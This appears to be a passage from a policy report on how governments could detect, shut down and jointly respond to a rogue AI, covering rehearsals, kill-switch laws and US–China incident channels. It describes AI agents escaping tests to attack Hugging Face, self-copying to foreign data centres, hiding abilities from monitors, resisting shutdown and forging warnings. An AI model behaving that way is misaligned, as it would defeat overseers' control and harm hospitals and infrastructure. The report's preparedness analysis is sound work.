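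The published account includes much praise from the participating companies but does not describe anything that went wrong. Dave Ratner, an executive at the security firm HYAS, did observe that criminals had not taken part and would not follow the agreed procedures, and his point applies even more to a rogue AI that has read those procedures.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise closer to a rogue AI emergency. Its players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and later saw signs of foreign interference. A real emergency would probably also begin with officials unsure whether they had one.

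### What the AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026, Axios reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (reproduced in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The executives expected the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

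According to Axios, the companies were mainly preparing for a public and political revolt, though Tom's Hardware compares this planning to the Pentagon's war games. The planning focused on educating members of Congress. The companies knew that new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and they wanted to influence which measures politicians would turn to after a disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they were preparing their proposals before the policy window opened.

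That is sensible for a company, but it would not help a hospital whose computers had stopped working. OpenAI may also be rehearsing the technical response. Its spokesperson said that teams work through a range of scenarios, which the company does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders cannot tell how well prepared either company is without knowing the scenarios, who takes part and what the companies changed afterwards. Governments could ask to join the exercises, since they would have to work with the same people in an emergency.

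### What rehearsals can and cannot show

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find gaps in a plan. If six officials all assume that someone else can order a data centre to close, two hours of discussion may be enough to expose the mistake. Participants also meet people they might later need to call. But an exercise cannot show how likely an emergency is, and it is weak evidence of what people would do in one, because participants lose no money, are not short of sleep, have working telephones and sit in the same room.

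Rehearsals can reveal problems that are still not fixed when a real emergency comes. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane called Pam that flooded New Orleans, and they recognised that many residents without cars would be unable to leave. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

Drills in which people carry out the actual steps provide better evidence. An organiser could telephone every emergency contact without warning and count how many answered, or ask cloud companies to isolate some real machines during planned maintenance and time them. But it would take many trials to show that a weakest-link task was likely to succeed. If 300 operators isolated their systems without a failure, we could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1%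 would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and that is roughly the reliability each of 100 operators would need for a 90% chance that all of them succeed. Drills would also measure only how often human error causes failure, and an AI that tried to interfere could cause more failures.

RAND plans to repeat its scenario with some details changed, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. If RAND assigned similar players to each group, comparing groups with and without that help would be more informative than running the same discussion again.

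In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended regular emergency drills, a dedicated AI emergency unit, and a clearer division of duties among US agencies. The division of duties probably has to come first, because officials can't usefully rehearse an order until they know who is allowed to give it.

### Who can order a shutdown in the United States?

The US government has already taken AI models offline once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The ban was temporary, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that Mythos later returned in a limited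 form with more safeguards.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

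The legal basis was also in doubt. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government has often sent such letters about computer chips but never one so broad. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a customer who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce might reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the department has previously said that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as a release. The company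 Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

This power has a more basic limitation against a rogue AI. It only stops foreigners from using a model, and Anthropic closed access to everyone only because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. A similar letter would not have required OpenAI to stop those tests if everyone running them had been American.

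Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July that would create a clearer power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to stop or restrict an AI system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these had happened:

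- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

Only the second condition requires anyone to be harmed, so the secretary could act before a disaster. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records for investigators and tell users about the order. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. That would be severe for the smallest companies covered, which earn about $500 million a year from their AI, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in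 more than that every day.

The bill has two large gaps. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it applies only to companies that offer their systems to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack on another company still counts as testing, but nobody should have to settle that during an emergency. The order would also go to the company that operates the AI, which might no longer be able to stop a copy that had escaped to somebody else's computers. The bill was still in a House committee on 26 November.

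Other American laws cover some of those computers. In April 2021, a court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete hackers' programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI could seek similar warrants against copies of an AI, but it would have to know where they were. The president can close communications networks during a war or the threat of one, under a 1934 law that Congress extended to telephone and telegraph lines in 1942. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and it is unclear whether an attack by an AI that no country controls would count as war. After the president declares a grid emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to electricity companies for 15 days at a time. Congress created that power to keep the grid working, so it would be hard to use it to justify a deliberate blackout.

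### Who can order a shutdown in Europe and Britain?

The European Union has a more explicit power over models. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, or systems used only for defence or national security. The procedure also depends on officials having time to evaluate the model and talk to the provider.

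Data centres come under a separate EU directive on cybersecurity, under which member states must let their authorities give cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or deal with an incident. This power is closer to what responders would need. But each country applies the directive through its own law, so responding to an AI spread across the EU could involve 27 governments. Those governments also still decide whether to shut down networks for national security.

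The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers very broad powers to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm to people's welfare. Such threats include disruption to communications, energy, money and food, and the regulations can allow property to be taken or destroyed. Ministers could probably use the Act to close a data centre or delete an AI. They must be satisfied that the measures are proportionate and that existing laws are not enough. They relied on other laws even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so these powers remain untested against an AI.

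| Target | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Export controls on foreign access, disputed | Commission can restrict or withdraw models on the market | Emergency regulations, untested |
| Data centre | Court orders for particular machines | National authorities can instruct operators | Emergency regulations, untested |
| Network | President in war or threat of war, untested for the internet | National governments under their own laws | Ministers can have the regulator suspend a provider |

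All three would need another government's help to use any of these powers on a computer abroad. Within their own borders, they have more ways to act than a single "kill switch", but most of the powers were designed for something else. Officials could ask their lawyers now which law they would use to isolate a data centre at short notice, and draft the order in advance.

### When emergency powers outlast the emergency

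Broad powers are open to abuse. Critics of the June order suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had cut off as a supplier earlier in the year. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The order's secrecy made the suspicion hard to answer, though the lack of such plans does not prove a political motive. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

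In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, proposed limits on how American state governors could use emergency powers against AI. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any dangerous event that people cause, and allow the governor to respond by suspending regulations, restricting movement and taking private property. Under Cato's proposal, a governor would need verifiable findings to declare an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. Legislatures would also decide beforehand which emergency powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

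The pandemic showed what can happen without such rules. Michigan's governor relied partly on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck it down in October 2020. In Pennsylvania, the legislature voted to end the governor's emergency, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2020 that he must have a chance to veto the decision. The following year, voters amended the state constitution to limit declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato criticizes states for making these changes after the powers had been used, when the argument had become partisan.

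The usual reply is that delay also kills people. If an AI doubled its number of copies every 12 hours, waiting three days for permission would leave responders with 64 times as many to find. Cato answers that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis. That holds for the 14-day vote, but the need for independent findings could still delay a governor. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their report 46 days after the attack began. A governor would need authority to act on preliminary evidence, with the independent findings due before the legislature votes.

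Cato also wants to exclude the power to commandeer property, but a complete exclusion goes too far for this kind of emergency. If an AI were running on a private cluster whose owner refused to switch it off, officials might have to take control of the machines. A narrow power to disconnect and hold specific computers, with compensation for the owner, would be safer than a general right of seizure or no power at all.

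There is also some evidence that stronger emergency powers do not save lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' emergency constitutions in 2022 and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the higher death tolls, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with such constitutions may also differ in other ways that raise the death toll, such as weaker buildings or less honest officials. A rogue AI, unlike a flood, might also spread faster while a government waits for permission to act, so the finding is only a modest argument against quick action on one.

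Speed matters most at the start of an emergency, but officials become more likely to abuse their powers as it goes on. A law can therefore let officials act immediately but make it increasingly hard for them to continue. Britain's emergency regulations work roughly this way. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. With a rogue AI, officials could always say that a hidden copy might remain, so at each renewal legislators would need to ask what the search had found since the last vote and which restrictions it still required.

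## Can rival states respond together?

If a rogue AI copied itself from California to a data centre in Shanghai, no American official could order anyone there to shut it down. Washington would have to tell Beijing what had happened, and Beijing would have to believe it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such messages, but by late November they had not announced which incidents it would cover or who would staff it. Rival states have kept similar channels open for decades, but they have had more trouble getting a government to report a danger it created.

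### Why a government might stay silent

A government that loses control of an AI might not warn rival states. The most obvious reason is embarrassment, especially if it has told its citizens that its AI is safe. Secrecy may matter more, because a useful warning would describe what the model can do, which software flaws it exploits and where it has been running. If the model belonged to an intelligence agency, the warning might also reveal that the project existed. The government might also fear that a rival would attack while the government's networks were in disarray, or would keep developing AI while the government's own companies stopped to investigate.

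Governments that report a danger promptly sometimes suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Such a response gives the next government that finds a dangerous variant a reason to delay reporting it.

A simple calculation shows when honesty pays. Let L be the damage that a government expects from admitting an incident, B the value of the help it would get, P the extra penalty if others catch it hiding the incident, and d the probability that they do. Admitting the incident costs L − B. Hiding it costs d(L + P) on average. So honesty pays only if

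d > (L − B)/(L + P)

If L is 10, B is 1 and P is 5, the government will report the incident only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 60%. If other countries promised not to punish prompt reports, and this cut L to 4, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

Exposure is probably less likely for AI than for a reactor accident, because fallout drifts across borders and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. By contrast, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. But help would be worth far more if copies of the AI had reached a rival's computers, since only the rival could switch those off. Once B is greater than L, a government should speak up even if nobody would otherwise find out.

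### Why the other side might not believe a warning

Suppose AI agents from a Chinese laboratory shut down American hospitals, and Beijing says it was an accident. Beijing would have good reason to say the same if it had ordered the attack. In RAND's exercise, players who suspected China treated a similar attack as an act of war.

The more often a dishonest sender would send the same warning, the less it should change the recipient's mind. Suppose Washington thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Beijing would report a real accident 90% of the time, and would claim an accident after an attack 60% of the time, the message raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If Beijing also sent evidence that an attacker would hand over only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 90%.

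A government might make its warning more convincing by sharing files that let American engineers recognise the AI on their own machines, or by visibly shutting down the data centre it came from. But this would reveal the kind of information that governments most want to protect, so they would be most reluctant to send the most convincing warnings.

The United States and China start with little trust in each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that President Trump at first called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state media called the same fears scaremongering meant to help the United States. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns that in this climate either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

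A rogue AI could exploit the mistrust by forging a warning or sending so many false ones that officials stopped reading them. The channel would therefore need its own equipment, and officials would have to exchange its keys in person beforehand.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

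The official U.S. and Chinese texts are nearly identical. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI" in both places. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while Beijing said it would happen in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms. Neither government defined an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification each would give the other.

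Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, gave more detail on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, which should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention testing, and that nobody had explained what either side should do after an alert.

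Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Published accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or the leaders' conversation replaced it. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the countries would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

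Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns what governments allow their own AI to do, so it would not help much with a system that had stopped obeying its government or its developer.

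### Which incidents, and who would report them?

Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

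Triolo's trigger gives an earlier warning, which matters with an AI that can copy itself, but it could produce many minor notices. One solution would be for technical staff to exchange notices about small break-ins. An incident involving nuclear command systems would go quickly to both leaders, as Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, recommends.

Triolo also points out that before governments could share information about serious incidents, each would have to make its own companies report them. Companies may not recognise an incident right away, since even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July. The American deadlines described earlier are set by California and New York laws, which require companies to report to state officials. Unless those officials forwarded a report at once, the AI could spread to China before the federal government learned of it.

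The person who receives a message must be able to understand it and have the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution with both. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models, but it can't regulate them. The security agencies have more power but know less about how the models behave. China divides the work among at least as many bodies, and none is clearly empowered to evaluate the most capable models.

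A dialogue between the United States and China has already failed, partly because it lacked an institution with both technical knowledge and authority over the models. Diplomats and White House staff ran the talks when the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, and the channel did not survive the change of American president. US staffing is still unstable. The White House cyber director's office had been trying to take the lead on advanced AI when Trump replaced its director in November 2026, after a series of technology outages.

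### The hotline, the nuclear convention and the health regulations

Governments have faced the same questions about triggers and senders before. Three earlier arrangements answered them differently.

| | Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | Early notification convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Either leader's decision | An accident that may send a significant amount of radiation abroad | One of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four tests |
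| Sender | One leader's staff | The government responsible for the site | A national office on duty day and night |
| Recipient | The other leader | Affected countries and the IAEA | The WHO |
| Deadline | None | Immediately | 24 hours after assessing the event |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following year, the two countries installed a direct line. It used teletype machines rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour.

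The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose. In an AI emergency, a country might need to send a similar message, for example to explain why it was suddenly cutting its network links.

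The hotline has also carried claims that the recipient did not believe. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had invited them, which Carter publicly called false. The hotline worked best when both sides wanted to avoid an unplanned war. It did not oblige either side to admit an accident, but a separate 1971 agreement did, for any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war.

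The nuclear accident convention created a broader duty after Chernobyl. The responsible government must report the time, place and nature of the accident, either directly to the countries at risk or through the IAEA, and then keep them informed. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the day it began, when the tsunami's damage was already visible worldwide.

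A less visible case went worse. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied having an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in Europe, so Russia may not have had a duty to report. But the convention lets the government responsible for an accident judge first whether it must report it, and that government has the most reason to hide it.

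The health regulations leave less to that government's discretion. Officials have 48 hours to assess an event. They must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on press reports and rumours. It asks the government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

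Covid-19 tested almost every step. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked the Chinese authorities about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, a day late. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus's genome early in January, but no one made it public until 11 January, when one team published it without official permission. Officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

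Many of the governments that received the warning also responded badly, doing little for weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Even a prompt warning would have been of limited use to a government with no plan for acting on it. The regulations contain no penalties for late reports, and the WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

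The four questions may be the most useful thing to copy for AI, because they let officials act before they understand an event. An AI version might ask whether a system is acting outside its developer's control, whether it can reach computers abroad, whether it is hiding or resisting shutdown, and whether it could do serious harm. The July agents met at least the first two conditions, so a rule requiring a message after two yeses would have applied on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what had happened. The WHO's right to investigate rumours would also be worth copying, since the victim of an escaped AI may notice it before the developer does.

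### When nobody answers

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a secure line the two militaries had agreed to set up 15 years earlier. China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

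The equipment worked, so a better telephone would not have helped. Chinese strategists have long worried that reliable crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so might encourage them to do it. Refusing to talk is also an easy way to express anger.

Regular meetings have been interrupted in the same way. Since 1998 the US and Chinese militaries have had an agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Meetings meant to prevent accidents had stopped for about 20 months, during one of the tensest periods in the relationship.

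The record includes some successes. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a surprise attack, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming. By November 2026 relations had improved. The two militaries met in Washington early that month to discuss crisis communication, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a further meeting on safety at sea in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

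An AI channel could avoid some of these problems by carrying written messages, as the 1963 hotline did. A written warning arrives even when a minister is refusing telephone calls to make a point. Beijing would also lose more by ignoring a warning about an AI on its own networks than it lost by refusing to discuss a balloon that had already been shot down.

### How much cooperation is possible?

Some experts believe rivals can cooperate on a few shared dangers while competing on everything else. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The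 suspension of the military talks in 2022 counts against their model, although the talks eventually resumed.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the US lead in AI is so small that China still believes it can catch up, which gives each side a reason to protect what it knows. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also set a limit, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

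The two camps disagree less than it seems, since McGuire also thinks talks could build confidence, but their predictions differ. If narrow cooperation is possible, the governments would likely publish a threshold within a year or so, name permanent technical staff, rehearse together, and keep the channel open during the next quarrel over Taiwan or computer chips. Their warnings would include enough technical detail for the recipient to search its own networks. If competition leaves room only for notification, warnings would be rare and vague, would mostly arrive after journalists had reported the incident, and would stop when relations worsened.

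The events of November fit both predictions. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Three days later the leaders still met and talked about AI, but they did not announce a threshold. A better test would be an incident in which one country's AI did real damage in the other, because a government would then have the most to lose by admitting responsibility.

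Cooperation may also begin with a subject that helps least against a rogue AI. Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups the most promising subject for early agreement. Starting there is sensible diplomacy because neither government has to admit a fault, which was also largely true of smallpox. A rogue AI, however, would most likely come from a laboratory in one of the two countries. In the Asia Society briefing, even a modest set of arrangements is expected to take one to two years, and cooperation on loss of control appears only in the most optimistic scenario.

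Notification alone would still help, because it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack and would give network operators time to prepare. But it would not remove any copies of the AI. To remove them, each government would have to search its own country's computers and tell the other truthfully what it found.

### Countries without a channel

Most countries have no developer of highly capable models, and the agreement between Washington and Beijing gives them no place in the channel. Some of them might still be harmed first, because an escaped AI would have reason to use rented computers in countries with little monitoring. A hospital there may have nobody able to recognise the cause of a failure.

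Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, yet it reportedly waited months to hear about the agents in its health portal. A poorer country with no security agreement and few specialists might hear even later, or never. In the calculation above, the penalty for hiding an incident is small when the victim cannot retaliate, so the great powers have less reason to be honest with weak countries than with each other.

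They do have one selfish reason to warn every country, because an unwarned country could reinfect the others. Countries depend on each other in a similar way after a nuclear accident, and the 1986 convention requires a government to tell any country that fallout may reach, even one that has never built a reactor. An AI agreement could require the same, and an existing international body could pass on the warnings. American opposition to global governance would be an obstacle, even though a duty to warn does not let anyone control another country's AI.

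Smaller countries could begin without permission from either power. Their computer emergency teams already exchange reports of attacks, and could agree on how to describe attacks that seem to involve autonomous agents. Countries that buy or host AI systems could also write a duty to warn into their contracts. China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026), and each government could ask for prompt notice of incidents as part of the deal. A small country that noticed an escaped AI could make it much harder for the government responsible to stay silent, as Sweden did after Chernobyl.
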